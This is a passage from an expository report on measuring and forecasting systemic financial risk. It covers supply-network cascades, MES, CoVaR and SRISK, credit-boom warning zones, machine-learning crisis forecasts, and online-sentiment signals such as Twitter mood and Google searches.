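This search found 86 amplifying pairs, as well as some groups of three, four and five. In 28 of the pairs, joint failure cut output by more than 90 percent. The two companies in the worst pair would cause 0.36 percent damage if they failed separately and 94 percent if they failed together, 257 times as much. In the smaller network around Ecuador's soft-drink industry, where the researchers could check every pair, the search found all the pairs that were both destructive and strongly amplified.

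Both companies in the worst pair repair metal products. One has 94.3 percent of the market and the other has 2.4 percent, but the smaller one supplies a company on the plateau. If only the smaller one fails, the model assumes that its customers can switch to other suppliers. If only the larger one fails, a few customers stop operating and the failures spread no further. If both fail, only 3.3 percent of the market is left, and the smaller company's lost sales equal about 74 percent of what remains, so the model treats it as nearly impossible to replace. The plateau company then fails, and its failure spreads through the economy.

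It is hard to tell from market shares which joint failures would do the most damage. In the supply network around Ecuador's seafood industry, the joint failure of a large cargo handler and a much smaller one cut output by 35 percent, but losing the two largest cut it by only 6.7 percent. In 17 of the 32 most destructive pairs, both cascades damaged the same industry, even if the companies were in different industries. One such pair was a maker of steam boilers and a soft-drink company.

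DebtRank could not have revealed any of this because it has no mechanism for replacing a lost partner, so the losses from two failures never exceed the sum of the separate losses. The N−1 rule for power grids tests one failure at a time, so it also misses any extra losses that arise when two failures combine.

The absolute figures deserve scepticism, since no country has ever lost four fifths of its output because one company closed. The tax data contain only yearly totals, without inventories, imports or exactly what each company makes. In the model, companies can't sign up new suppliers or outbid others for scarce parts. Fialkowski and colleagues accept that a real cascade might take months, giving companies time to do both, and that their results may be an upper bound. They argue that a more realistic model would still show amplification as long as replacement can still fail under strain.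 That seems right, though nobody has yet checked the model's dangerous pairs against actual failures.

### Where the danger is, but not when

A government can use such maps to identify which small factory needs a backup, or which two companies should not be on the same flood plain, but not to predict when a company will catch fire or go bankrupt.

Lists of dangerous companies go out of date. Of the 32 companies on the Hungarian plateau in 2016, 12 had left a year later and others had taken their places. Fialkowski and colleagues again found destructive groups when they repeated their search on Ecuador's records for 2010, but only three of the strongly amplified pairs appeared in both years.

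After a disaster, a map could also help forecast how far the damage will spread, since the authorities would know which companies had stopped operating and could work out which customers would run short. That would require recent data and some idea of how long inventories last. Ecuador's records were 11 years old when the study appeared.

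## Systemic risk measured from market prices

A listed bank's share price is public, changes throughout the trading day, and reflects what investors expect, including losses that have not yet reached the accounts. As Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret (2025) point out in *Systemic Risk Measures*, regulators' capital ratios made banks look well protected before the crisis of 2007–09. Researchers can also use prices without a list of loans, because if two banks have lent to each other or own the same bonds, trouble at one should lower the share prices of both.

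Shares also fall together when the same bad news affects both banks, and prices alone are rarely enough to tell which of the two happened. Price-based measures can therefore identify firms that do badly together without explaining why. They also miss firms without listed shares, such as many private credit funds.

### Marginal expected shortfall

The marginal expected shortfall (MES) of a bank is its average loss on the market's worst days, usually the worst 5 percent:

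MESᵢ = −E[*R*ᵢ | *R*ₘ ≤ *q*]

Here *R*ᵢ is the bank's return, *R*ₘ is the market's return, and *q* is the cutoff for the market's worst 5 percent of days. In 100 trading days there are five such days. If the bank's shares fell by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 percent on those days, its MES is the average, 4 percent.

Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring Systemic Risk*, adapted marginal expected shortfall (MES) from a method banks use to divide their risk among trading desks. Suppose one bank makes up 60 percent of the banking sector's market value and has an MES of 4 percent, and a second bank makes up the rest and has an MES of 1.5 percent. On the sector's worst days, the sector loses an average of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 3 percent, and the first bank accounts for 2.4 points of that.

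### CoVaR

Unlike MES, which measures how a bank does on bad days for the market, CoVaR measures how the financial system does when a bank is doing badly. It builds on value at risk (VaR), a standard risk measure within banks. If a bank's weekly VaR is 10 percent at the 95 percent level, its shares lose more than 10 percent in one week out of 20.

CoVaR is the VaR of the whole system when a particular bank is in distress, meaning that the bank's loss equals its own VaR. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2008), in *CoVaR*, measure the bank's contribution to systemic risk as a difference:

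ΔCoVaRᵢ = CoVaR(system | bank *i* at its VaR) − CoVaR(system | bank *i* at its median)

If the system's VaR is 8 percent when the bank is in distress and 5 percent when the bank has an ordinary week, the bank's ΔCoVaR is 3 points. Researchers estimate it with quantile regression, which fits a line to the bad end of the system's losses instead of their average. ΔCoVaR is the slope of that line times the difference between the bank's VaR and its median loss. An "exposure" version measures how much the bank's VaR rises when the system is in distress.

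A bank's own risk is a poor guide to its ΔCoVaR. A chart of 2006 data in Liberty Street Economics (2011), the New York Fed's blog, showed only a weak link between banks' VaR and their ΔCoVaR, so a regulator who looked only at VaR would have misjudged how much many banks contributed to systemic risk.

Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues object that CoVaR can give the same score to firms with very different volatilities. If returns are normally distributed, β is ρσₛ/σᵢ, where ρ is the bank's correlation with the system and σₛ and σᵢ are the volatilities of the system and the bank. The distance from the bank's median loss to its VaR is 1.645σᵢ. ΔCoVaR is the product of the two, 1.645ρσₛ, so banks that are equally correlated with the system have the same ΔCoVaR even if one is much more volatile. Under the same assumption, MES is about 2.06ρσᵢ, so the more volatile bank scores higher.

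### SRISK

Neither formula includes debt, although a 40 percent fall in the share price hardly matters to a firm that owes little and may ruin a bank with leverage of 20. Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, add it. SRISK is the amount of equity a firm would be expected to lack after a severe fall in the market:

SRISK = *kD* − (1 − *k*) × *W* × (1 − LRMES)

Here *D* is the firm's debt, *W* is the market value of its equity, *k* is the share of assets it should hold as equity, and LRMES (long-run MES) is the share of its equity it would lose in the crisis.

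Suppose a bank has debt of 900 and equity of 100, *k* is 8 percent, and the bank would lose 40 percent of its equity in a crisis. Today it needs equity of 80 and has 100. In the crisis its equity falls to 60 and its assets to 960, so it needs 76.8 and is short by 16.8. The formula gives the same answer: 0.08 × 900 − 0.92 × 60 = 16.8. If its debt were 500, it would have 15.2 more equity than it needed in the crisis.

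To estimate LRMES, Brownlees and Engle model how the volatility of the bank and the market changes from day to day, simulate many possible futures, and average the bank's losses in those where the market falls by more than 10 percent in a month. Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret use a 40 percent fall over six months. The size of the fall made little difference to the rankings in calm years. But in March 2008, the correlation between rankings based on 10 percent and 20 percent falls was only 0.59, although Brownlees and Engle found the top of the ranking fairly stable.

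The sum of SRISK over all firms that would be short of capital in a crisis estimates what a government would have to pay to rescue the financial system. Brownlees and Engle leave out firms with a surplus because sound banks are unlikely to give their spare capital to failing ones during a crisis.

A Federal Reserve (2020) staff note argues that SRISK is still biased downward because a firm's surplus in a mild crisis offsets its shortfall in a bad one. Suppose a bank with debt of 700 and equity of 100 is equally likely to lose 20 or 60 percent of its equity. It has a surplus of 17.6 in the first case and a shortfall of 19.2 in the second, which SRISK averages to a shortfall of 0.8. But the surplus in the first case can't cover the shortfall in the second, so the expected shortfall is half of 19.2, or 9.6.

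### Connectedness

MES, CoVaR and SRISK compare each firm with the market or the financial system as a whole, while connectedness measures compare firms with one another. Monica Billio and colleagues (2012) applied two connectedness measures to banks, insurers, hedge funds and brokers. The first, principal components analysis, measures how much of the movement in the firms' returns comes from a few common factors. If all the returns rose and fell in step, one factor would explain all of the movement.

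The second is a Granger-causality test, which checks whether one firm's past returns help predict another's returns beyond what the other firm's own past returns predict. Four firms have 12 possible links, so if three pass the test, a quarter of the possible links exist. A group of 100 firms has 9,900 possible links, and about 495 would pass by chance at the usual 5 percent level even if no firm's returns predicted another's. A rise in the number of links is therefore more informative than the number itself. Billio and colleagues found that connectedness rose sharply before and during crises, and that the financial sector became more connected in the years before 2008.

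Francis Diebold and Kamil Yilmaz (2014) instead forecast how volatile each firm's shares will be and divide the uncertainty in that forecast according to which firm's shocks cause it. If shocks to bank B account for 30 percent of the uncertainty about bank A's volatility, and shocks to A account for 20 percent of the uncertainty about B's, total connectedness is the average, 25 percent, and A receives more than it transmits.

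These methods measure prediction, which may not be causation, and much of the interaction between banks occurs within a day. Duong, Moneta and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporaneous Transmission Networks and Systemic Risk in European Banking*, tried to determine the direction of same-day effects among 51 listed European banks. Their method needs strong assumptions, including that each bank's shocks are independent of the others', and their full-sample model failed their test of independence. When they repeated the estimation, the banks that mainly transmit shocks, which a supervisor would most like to know, were usually harder to identify again than the banks that mainly receive them.

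### Rankings before the crisis of 2007–09

Brownlees and Engle calculated SRISK for large American financial firms using only the data available at each date. The table gives the five firms with the largest shares of total SRISK, in percent.

| March 2005 | March 2007 | March 2008 | March 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae 28.2 | Morgan Stanley 23.5 | Citigroup 16.6 | Citigroup 17.5 |
| Freddie Mac 21.4 | Freddie Mac 22.1 | Merrill Lynch 9.5 | Bank of America 14.1 |
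| Morgan Stanley 12.7 | Fannie Mae 17.3 | Morgan Stanley 9.1 | JPMorgan Chase 13.6 |
| Bear Stearns 9.2 | Bear Stearns 13.1 | Fannie Mae 8.9 | Wells Fargo 8.5 |
| Lehman Brothers 6.1 | Lehman Brothers 12.6 | Freddie Mac 8.9 | AIG 8.0 |

The 2007 list is impressive because, within 18 months, Bear Stearns had been sold in distress, Lehman was bankrupt, and the government had taken control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. But Citigroup and AIG looked adequately capitalised until July 2007, and AIG was still outside the top ten in March 2008, six months before its rescue. Brownlees and Engle acknowledge that SRISK ignores commitments that don't appear on the balance sheet. That may be part of the reason, since AIG's trouble came from guarantees it had sold.

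Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues tested MES and leverage against three outcomes: the capital shortfalls that regulators found in their 2009 stress tests, the fall in share prices, and the rise in the cost of insuring each firm's debt. MES and leverage together helped explain which firms did worst. A firm's volatility and its losses on its own worst days explained little.

### What the measures add

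If returns are bell-shaped, MES equals the market's average loss on its worst days multiplied by the bank's beta, the ordinary measure of how strongly a share moves with the market. When the market loses 3 percent on those days, a bank with a beta of 1.5 has an MES of 4.5 percent. Ranking banks by MES would then give the same order as ranking them by beta. In a 2017 survey, Sylvain Benoit and colleagues warned that the price-based measures may mostly capture ordinary market risk. But real returns are not bell-shaped, and Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues found that beta explained less of the damage in 2007–09 than MES did.

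SRISK is calculated partly from a firm's size and leverage, so it should be judged by whether it improves on them. Its rank correlation with either never exceeded 0.40 in Brownlees and Engle's data, but ties probably lowered these correlations, since only nine of the roughly 95 firms had a positive SRISK in March 2007 and the rest were tied at zero. A better test is whether SRISK helps explain how much emergency support firms drew from the Federal Reserve after March 2008. Size, volatility, industry and the earlier fall in the share price accounted for 18.2 percent of the variation, and adding SRISK produced a small gain, to 21.5 percent.

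Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret provide the longest test. They also compare how well the measures predict which listed American banks will fail within a year. Their data start in 1959 and include 51 failures, counting banks that needed government assistance. The scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Ranking banks by | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ΔCoVaR | 0.56 |
| MES | 0.65 |
| Exposure ΔCoVaR | 0.69 |
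| Balance-sheet model (profits, funding, growth) | 0.85 |
| Leverage at market prices | 0.88 |
| SRISK divided by market value | 0.91 |

Most of the predictive power comes from leverage, which still depends on prices because it uses the market value of equity. The elaborate part of the calculation adds only about 0.03 to the score. Over three and five years, the balance-sheet model did better than any price-based measure. Combining the two kinds of data gave the best scores at every horizon, including 0.93 for one year, but the researchers scored the combined model on the same failures they had used to fit it.

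Even a score of 0.91 would leave a supervisor with many false alarms. At most about 200 of the 30,889 quarterly observations came in the year before a failure. A model that flagged four fifths of those and a tenth of the others would give about 160 correct warnings and about 3,000 false alarms.

### Calm prices in a boom

The main objection to all these measures is that market prices fluctuate little while risk is building. In a boom, shares rarely fall together, so measured risk is low, which encourages banks to borrow more. Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov called this the volatility paradox. Rules based on current measures would be lax in the boom and strict in the crisis, when banks can least afford to raise capital.

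The record supports the objection. Total SRISK for the large American firms stayed near $100 billion from January 2005 to July 2007, by which time the subprime losses were already news. It then quadrupled in about six months and peaked at about $800 billion in September 2008. Across the modern episodes that Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret studied, average SRISK was about 21 percent of a firm's market value three years before the stress began, 12 percent one year before, and 10 percent during it. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because three years before one episode can be the middle of another. They date the European debt crisis from March 2011, for example, and March 2008 was during the global financial crisis.

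Adrian and Brunnermeier propose a "forward" ΔCoVaR, which predicts a bank's future contribution to systemic risk from characteristics that grow in a boom, such as leverage, size and reliance on short-term funding. They calculate that its value at the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR that followed in the crisis. The forward measure loses some of the appeal of market prices because most of its warning comes from the balance sheet.

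Brownlees and Engle also found that growth in total SRISK predicted falls in industrial production up to a year later. Stefano Giglio, Bryan Kelly and Seth Pruitt had reported in 2015 that many systemic-risk measures could not predict downturns. Brownlees and Engle reply that the 2015 study's data, from 1946 to 2011, contained too few financial crises for a fair test. The same objection applies to their own data, which cover only 2003 to 2012.

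Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret ask which firms suffer most once market stress arrives, unlike researchers who train machine-learning models to forecast when it will occur. They identified 21 episodes of stress between 1902 and 2023 from historical accounts and from the extra interest that investors demanded on riskier bonds. For each episode, they calculated firms' risk measures from data up to the previous quarter.

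Across different episodes, non-banks with a higher ΔCoVaR had less volatile shares, but among firms within the same episode, those with a higher ΔCoVaR had more volatile shares, as the theory predicts. The measures also worked better in severe crises. An extra point of ΔCoVaR was associated with about 3 points more volatility in the Great Depression and the crisis of 2007–09, and with almost none in milder episodes.

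This is a fair defence, and a supervisor can use a ranking without knowing when the next crisis will come. But the rankings were only weakly related to how firms fared. Within an episode, MES and firm size together explained 5.5 percent of the variation in volatility between firms and less than 1 percent of the variation in returns. Two of the three researchers had also helped invent the measures they tested.

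### March 2023

MES and SRISK both estimate how a firm would do if the whole market fell, but three large American banks failed in early 2023 without such a fall. Between January and May, corporate credit spreads rose by 0.15 percentage points, compared with 6.44 in the crisis of 2007–09, and the S&P 500 gained 2.5 percent. Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret include this episode among the 21 episodes they study and the three banks among their 51 failures, so their pooled results provide little evidence about 2023 in particular.

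The SRISK formula gives a rough estimate of Silicon Valley Bank's capital shortfall. The bank ended 2022 with liabilities of about $195 billion and shares worth about $14 billion. Under an 8 percent capital requirement, it needed nearly $17 billion of equity even without a crisis, and if its shares had then lost 40 percent, it would have been about $8 billion short. SRISK would therefore have marked the bank as weak more than two months before the run. But its shares had already lost about two thirds of their value in a year, so investors could see that something was wrong without the formula. The formula also ignores how much of the bank's deposits were uninsured, which made it vulnerable to a run.

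## Forecasting crises from economic and market records

Share prices fluctuate little while risk is building. Borrowing, however, grows during a boom, and many countries have records of it going back more than a century. Crises are too rare for one country's records to reveal a pattern, so economists pool data from many countries.

### Credit booms before banking crises

Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor (2012) collected annual data on lending, money and output in 14 developed countries from 1870 to 2008 and identified 79 major banking crises. They tested whether inflation-adjusted growth in bank lending over the previous five years helped predict a crisis. An increase of one standard deviation in lending growth raised the chance of a crisis by 2.8 percentage points, compared with an average chance of just under 4 percent a year. Their main model had an AUROC of 0.72.

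Schularick and Taylor scored that model on the same data they had used to fit it. When they forecast the years after 1983 from earlier data alone, the AUROC for those years fell from 0.76 to 0.65. Lending growth still did better than guessing, but not by much.

Before the Second World War, growth in the money supply (mainly cash and bank deposits) predicted crises about as well as growth in lending, because banks lent mostly what their customers had deposited. After the war, banks began to raise more of their funds in financial markets, and lending grew much faster than deposits. The AUROC of the money supply fell to 0.66, compared with 0.72 for lending. An economist choosing an indicator in 1939 by its past record could easily have picked the money supply, which became the weaker predictor after the war.

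In *Predictable Financial Crises*, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) found a much stronger warning when credit and asset prices boomed together. Their data cover 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 and include 50 crises. They place a country in the business "red zone" if three-year growth in business debt relative to GDP is in the top fifth of all observations and share price growth is in the top third. These thresholds are a rise of about 9 percent of GDP in business debt and about 30 percent after inflation in share prices. The household red zone uses household debt and house prices in the same way.

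A country in the business red zone had a 13 percent chance of a crisis within one year and 45 percent within three. For the household red zone, the chances were 14 and 37 percent. Greenwood and colleagues put the three-year chance in normal times at about 7 percent. They also tried a looser "yellow zone", which requires credit growth in the top two fifths and price growth in the top two thirds.

| Warning | Years with a warning | Crisis followed within three years | Crises preceded by a warning |
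|---|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 75 | 34 (45%) | 20 of 50 |
| Household red zone | 114 | 42 (37%) | 21 of 44 |
| Either red zone | 170 | 61 (36%) | 32 of 50 |
| Both red zones at once | 19 | 15 (79%) | 7 of 44 |
| Either yellow zone | 515 | 103 (20%) | 41 of 50 |

When a warning requires both red zones, four in five warnings are right, but a regulator who acts only on those warnings misses 37 of 44 crises. The yellow zone catches 41 of 50 crises, but four in five of its warnings are false. Seven of the nine crises it missed came soon after an earlier crisis in the same country, before credit and prices had time to boom again.

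The three-year limit makes the warnings look slightly less accurate than they were. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006 and its crisis began in 2007, so the warnings of 2002 and 2003 count as false even though they came from the same boom. However, the researchers set the cutoffs using data from the whole period, which no regulator had at the time. They report similar results with cutoffs that use only earlier data, and with a sample that ends before the 2008 crisis. But they chose the variables after two decades of research on many of the same crises, so the test is not fully out of sample.

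Crises also come from abroad. In 2007 Germany was far from a red zone, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in one. When Greenwood and colleagues added the share of countries in a red zone to their model, Germany's estimated chance of a crisis within three years was 37 percent, and its crisis came in 2008.

### The countries that 2008 hit hardest

Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel tried an apparently easier task: explaining, after the fact, why the 2008 crisis hurt some countries more than others. Their 2009 paper, *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, covered 107 countries and more than 60 suspected causes, all measured in 2006 or earlier. These included bank regulation, credit growth, house prices, trade deficits and currency reserves. They measured the damage by combining the changes in each country's output, share prices, exchange rate and credit rating.

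Only the rise in share prices before the crisis reliably predicted the damage; the rise in house prices and the quality of regulation did not. A shorter account, *Predicting Crises, Part II* (Rose and Spiegel, 2009), also reports some link with trade deficits and low reserves, and weaker evidence for credit growth and bank leverage. Rose and Spiegel tested 65 possible causes one at a time, so about three could have appeared significant by chance.

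Rose and Spiegel acknowledge that their measure of damage has flaws. It shows Japan as relatively unaffected, partly because the yen rose, although Japanese output fell very steeply in the winter of 2008–09. But the failure extended beyond 2008. In later work, they found that loose credit regulation went with worse damage in 2008 but often with less damage in the two previous global recessions.

They offer three explanations: the causes differed from country to country, one global shock hit every country, or the crisis spread from the United States. Their model leaves out links between countries, so it could not have explained a case like Germany's, where the danger came from abroad. This may be why their results differ so much from those of Greenwood and colleagues. Credit booms can help predict when crises will start without predicting how much each country will suffer once a crisis has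 become global.

The economic historian Michael Bordo (2017) raises a different objection, arguing that financial crises have had many causes and that many of those with serious recessions followed no credit-driven boom in asset prices. In his view, only the Great Depression and the crisis of 2007–09 clearly combined a serious recession with such a boom, and he has doubts about the Depression. The red-zone data partly support him, since 18 of the 50 crises had no red-zone warning. But the data also show that such booms are dangerous, even if crises can have other causes.

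### Machine learning against simple regression

Most of these forecasts use a logit or a similar regression, which gives each indicator a fixed weight and turns the total into a probability. Machine-learning methods can find more complicated patterns, such as when one indicator matters only if another is high. Researchers disagree about whether this improves the forecasts.

Johannes Beutel, Sophia List and Gregor von Schweinitz (2019) compared a logit with several machine-learning methods on about 45 years of data from advanced economies. The machine-learning methods often fitted past crises very closely, but the logit predicted better out of sample. Kristina Bluwstein and colleagues (2020) at the Bank of England found the opposite with data from 17 countries between 1870 and 2016. Their best method, which averages many decision trees, had an AUROC of about 0.87, against about 0.82 for the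 logit. The most useful indicators were credit growth and the slope of the yield curve, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. A flat or inverted curve was most worrying when interest rates were low and credit was growing fast, a combination of the sort that a plain logit misses.

Part of the difference may come from how the models were tested. Beutel and colleagues trained each model only on data from before the forecast date. The Bank of England study relied mainly on cross-validation, in which researchers hide part of the record, train the model on the rest and score it on the hidden part. The model can then learn from later crises, and perhaps from the same wave of crises in other countries. Such knowledge can raise a model's score considerably. When Schularick and Taylor let a simple regression use information about which years were bad worldwide, its AUROC rose from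 0.72 to 0.95. They dropped this version because no forecaster knows in advance which years will be bad.

But the Bank of England researchers also made forecasts from past data alone, and machine learning still mostly won.

Crisis definitions differ too. Of the three lists that Greenwood and colleagues compared, one records a crisis starting in 4.0 percent of country-years, another in 3.6 percent and the third in 2.6 percent. Two of the lists date Britain's last crisis to 2008 and 2007 respectively, and the other includes British crises in 1984 and 1995 that those two leave out. The same forecast could therefore be right by one list and wrong by another. But Beutel and colleagues found that the logit did better under more than one definition, so differing definitions are probably not the main reason.

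The most likely explanation is the amount of data. A flexible method needs many examples to tell a real pattern from a coincidence, and a sample that starts around 1970 contains few crises, many of them from the wave of 2007–08. A record that starts in 1870 has far more, but old crises may be a poor guide to new ones, as the failure of the money supply as a predictor shows. Even with the longer record, the advantage over the logit was about 0.05, less than half of what Schularick and Taylor's model lost when it forecast from past data alone.

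### Forecasting market stress months ahead

Banking crises happen once in a generation, but markets malfunction more often, so models have more examples to learn from. In 2025, BIS researchers published two attempts to forecast these malfunctions with machine learning.

Aldasoro, Hördahl and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting financial market stress with machine learning*, built a stress index for each of three American markets: government bonds, foreign exchange and short-term lending. Each index combines measures of volatility, the difficulty of trading, and price gaps that traders would normally close. They used 44 indicators to forecast each index one to twelve months ahead, and retrained the model every month on the previous 84 months.

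Some forecasts of financial stress predict the bad end of the range rather than the average. A 90th-percentile forecast is a level that stress should exceed only one time in ten. Quantile loss scores such a forecast by adding 0.9 for each point by which it was too low and 0.1 for each point by which it was too high. If the forecast is 2, the loss is 0.9 when stress turns out to be 3 and 0.1 when it turns out to be 1. A lower total is better.

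The benchmark was a simple autoregression, which forecasts stress from its own recent values. An ordinary regression with all 44 indicators beat it on the data used for fitting but did worse out of sample, where its loss for the government bond market at twelve months was 18 percent higher. A random forest, which averages many decision trees trained on different parts of the data, did better. It cut the loss by up to 27 percent, in the 90th-percentile forecast for foreign exchange three months ahead. It also beat the benchmark in short-term lending from two months ahead, but showed no significant gain for government bonds.

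In all three markets, current stress was among the best predictors of future stress, so much of the forecasting skill comes from the tendency of bad conditions to persist. The expected volatility of the euro against the dollar was the top predictor for foreign exchange. The data begin in 2003 and each forecast needs seven years of training, so the test could not include the crisis of 2007–09. Aldasoro and colleagues show that the forest describes the range of bad outcomes better than the benchmark, but they do not show how often a supervisor who acted on its forecasts would be right.

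*Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets* (Aquilina, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) has a narrower target, the gap between the direct euro-yen exchange rate and the rate obtained by going through the dollar. If a euro buys 1.10 dollars and a dollar buys 150 yen, a euro should buy 165 yen. If the direct price is different, traders can profit from the difference, and they normally close the gap within seconds. The researchers measured the gap every minute, calculated how much it varied each day, and averaged the daily figures over 20 days. Large variation is a sign that traders are unable or unwilling to close the gap as usual, and in the past it has often accompanied wider trouble.

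Their model is a recurrent neural network, which processes data in chronological order and retains information from earlier steps. It takes in more than 100 daily indicators and forecasts the average for the 20-day period that starts 60 business days later. An added component gives each indicator a weight that changes daily, so users can see which ones the forecast depends on. The researchers trained the network on data through 2020 and tested it on the next three and a half years.

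The network's forecasts rose before the British gilt crisis of September 2022 and more clearly before the bank failures of March 2023. It did not predict the market turmoil at the start of the pandemic, even though its training data included that episode. The turmoil began outside the financial system, so earlier market data contained no sign of it.

The simple autoregression, which mostly repeats the latest value, had smaller errors than the network. The difference was statistically significant, both over the whole test and on ten dates of known stress. Aquilina and colleagues consider the difference small, at 39 percent of the standard deviation of the target. They put more weight on another test, in which the network's forecasts explained 53 percent of the variation in the target, so the forecasts rose and fell with the target even though their level was wrong. But the researchers calculated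 the correction for the level from only 43 data points, all from the test period itself, so a supervisor in 2021 would not have had it.

In *Using machine learning to monitor financial markets*, a speech about both studies, Gelos (2025), a co-author of the second, argued that the network is useful because its forecasts are steadier than the autoregression's, so a change in them is more likely to mean something. Gelos also said that a useful tool must avoid false alarms. Steadiness alone does not show that the network avoids them, because a forecast can be steady without being accurate, and neither study counts false alarms.

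The second study also used a language model to explain the network's signals. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about 1,000 news articles from early July 2023, told it which indicators had unusual weights, and asked for three developments that a supervisor should watch. Its first item related to the sharp rise in American government bond yields that peaked that October. The researchers write that they chose this model because its training data ended in early 2023, but Google's documentation gives a cutoff of January 2025, so the training data may have covered that October. The training data of newer models covers even more of the past, so the only clean test is to record their warnings now and compare them with later events.

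This was a single example, which the researchers picked after it had happened. In January 2026 the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), a research group at the London School of Economics, presented both methods as promising for policymakers but called the prediction of market stress "elusive".

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 4 percent of years come just before a crisis, and a model flags 80 percent of these but also flags 20 percent of calm years, which is roughly the accuracy a good model can reach. Out of 1,000 years, 40 come before a crisis, and the model flags 32 of them. It also flags 192 of the 960 calm years. Only 32 of its 224 warnings, or one in seven, are correct.

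The model still has some value. The chance of a crisis is 14 percent after an alarm and about 1 percent without one, compared with 4 percent overall. But a supervisor who announced a coming crisis after every alarm would be wrong six times out of seven. For half the alarms to be right, the model would have to raise false alarms in only about 3 percent of calm years while still catching 80 percent of crises, and none of the models above comes close.

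The red-zone warnings were right more than a third of the time, partly because they counted any crisis within three years. About 12 percent of the country-years in that sample fell within the three years before a crisis, so even warnings issued at random would have been right about that often. A longer window makes a warning more likely to be right but less precise about when the crisis will come.

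### When acting on an alarm pays

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on if crises cost far more than precautions. Greenwood and colleagues consider a large increase in the capital that banks must hold. They assume that it lowers output by 1 percent for two years if no crisis was coming, and that it makes a crisis 30 percent less severe if one was. They put the total cost of a crisis at 150 percent of a year's GDP, because output usually stays below its pre-crisis path for many years.

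If one alarm in seven is correct, the six false alarms cost a total of 12 percent of a year's GDP. The correct one saves 30 percent of the 150 percent of GDP that a crisis costs, or 45 percent. Acting on every alarm therefore saves more than it costs, and would do so even if the measure made crises only 9 percent less severe. Under the same assumptions, Greenwood and colleagues calculate that regulators should choose a warning that catches about 68 percent of crises. Acting whenever a country enters either red zone would catch nearly as many, 64 percent.

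Whether acting on the alarms is worthwhile depends heavily on the cost of a crisis. If output recovered fully and the total loss were only 30 percent of GDP, acting on the correct alarm would save 9 percent of GDP, less than the 12 percent that the false ones cost. Greenwood and colleagues concede that their estimate of the loss may be too high if output was unusually high before the crisis. They also have no rigorous estimate of how much any given measure reduces the damage, so the assumed 30 percent reduction is an illustration.

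The study found that economic growth was close to normal in the three years after false red-zone warnings. This suggests that the booms that set off these warnings often end harmlessly, but it doesn't measure the cost of a needless intervention, because governments did not necessarily intervene in those years.

A regulator could also match its response to the warning level, using inexpensive measures such as closer bank inspections in the yellow zone and saving higher capital requirements or tighter mortgage limits for the red zone. Raising interest rates is more controversial because it slows the whole economy, and the economist Lars Svensson (2017) has argued against raising rates for this purpose.

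Warnings that last for years make precautions more expensive. If the American authorities had kept precautions in place from 2002 through 2006, at a cost of 1 percent of GDP a year, they would have spent 5 percent of a year's GDP before the crisis began. Under the same assumptions, they would have saved nine times that amount, but they would have seen no benefit during those five years.

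## Warning signals from search queries, news and social media

Economic statistics record what people have already done with their money. In the early 2010s, many researchers hoped to detect trouble sooner from what people typed online, because a worried investor may well search for information before selling.

### FuturICT's crisis observatories

FuturICT, a European research project that Helbing initiated, had the most ambitious plan. *The FuturIcT Knowledge Accelerator* (2010) describes "crisis observatories" for financial instability, conflicts and epidemics, along with a simulator of up to 10 billion interacting agents. *FuturICT* (2012) lists social media, public infrastructure, smartphones and sensors as the planned data sources.

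The planners were cautious about forecasting. *New Ways to Promote Sustainability and Social Well-Being* (2013) says the observatories would give early warnings "where possible", and *A planetary nervous system for social mining and collective awareness* (2013) acknowledges that predictions might be unreliable and useful only for short periods, like weather forecasts.

FuturICT was one of six finalists for EU grants of up to €1 billion over ten years, but in January 2013 the European Commission chose two others. The evidence on online warnings therefore comes from smaller projects, most of which used a single kind of data.

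### Twitter moods and the Dow Jones

Bollen, Mao and Zeng (2010), in *Twitter mood predicts the stock market*, collected 9.9 million tweets from February to December 2008 and kept those with phrases such as "I feel" or "makes me". They used word lists to turn these tweets into seven daily measures of mood. In Granger-causality tests, only the measure they called Calm consistently helped predict daily changes in the Dow Jones index of American shares, at lags of two to five days.

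They ran 49 of these tests, one for each of seven moods at each of seven lags, so we would expect two or three to pass at the 5 percent level by chance. Four passed, all for Calm at neighbouring lags, where the data largely overlap.

Bollen and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict whether the Dow would rise or fall on each of the 15 trading days from 1 to 19 December. With the mood measure Calm among its inputs, the network was right on 13 days, or 87 percent, and news outlets around the world reported the result. But it was right on 11 days, or 73 percent, without any mood data. A forecaster with 73 percent accuracy will get at least 13 days out of 15 right about one time in five. The researchers also tried seven combinations of mood data, the worst of which got only 7 days right.

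They chose those three weeks partly because the market had settled down and nothing unusual was happening, so the test could not show whether tweets warn of a crisis. When the Dow surged on 13 October, probably on news of a bank rescue, the Calm score stayed almost flat.

For *Shy of the Character Limit* (2017), Lachanski and Pav bought the tweets from Twitter and built their own measures of calm because the original software was proprietary. They found some effect in the months Bollen and colleagues had studied, though with a different pattern, and none once they added tweets from 2007. Their measures also failed to predict the market out of sample. They may have missed something that the original software picked up, but a real effect should not disappear in a longer sample. Derwent Capital Markets, a hedge fund that hired Bollen and Mao as consultants and traded on Twitter mood, closed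 in early 2012. Its assets sold at auction for about £120,000, against a guide price of £5 million.

### Searches for "debt"

*Quantifying Trading Behavior in Financial Markets Using Google Trends* (Preis, Moat and Stanley, 2013) tested the idea that investors look for information before they sell. It applied the same trading rule to weekly American Google search figures for each of 98 words. If searches for a word rose above their average for the previous three weeks, the rule sold the Dow at the start of the next week and bought it back a week later. If searches fell, it did the opposite. From January 2004 to February 2011, the rule would have earned 326 percent with the word "debt", before trading costs, while holding the Dow earned 16 percent.

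"Debt" performed best of the 98 words, finishing 2.3 standard deviations above average, but the best of 98 random trading rules would typically finish more than two standard deviations above average by luck alone. "Color" came second, and "restaurant" came fourth, ahead of "inflation".

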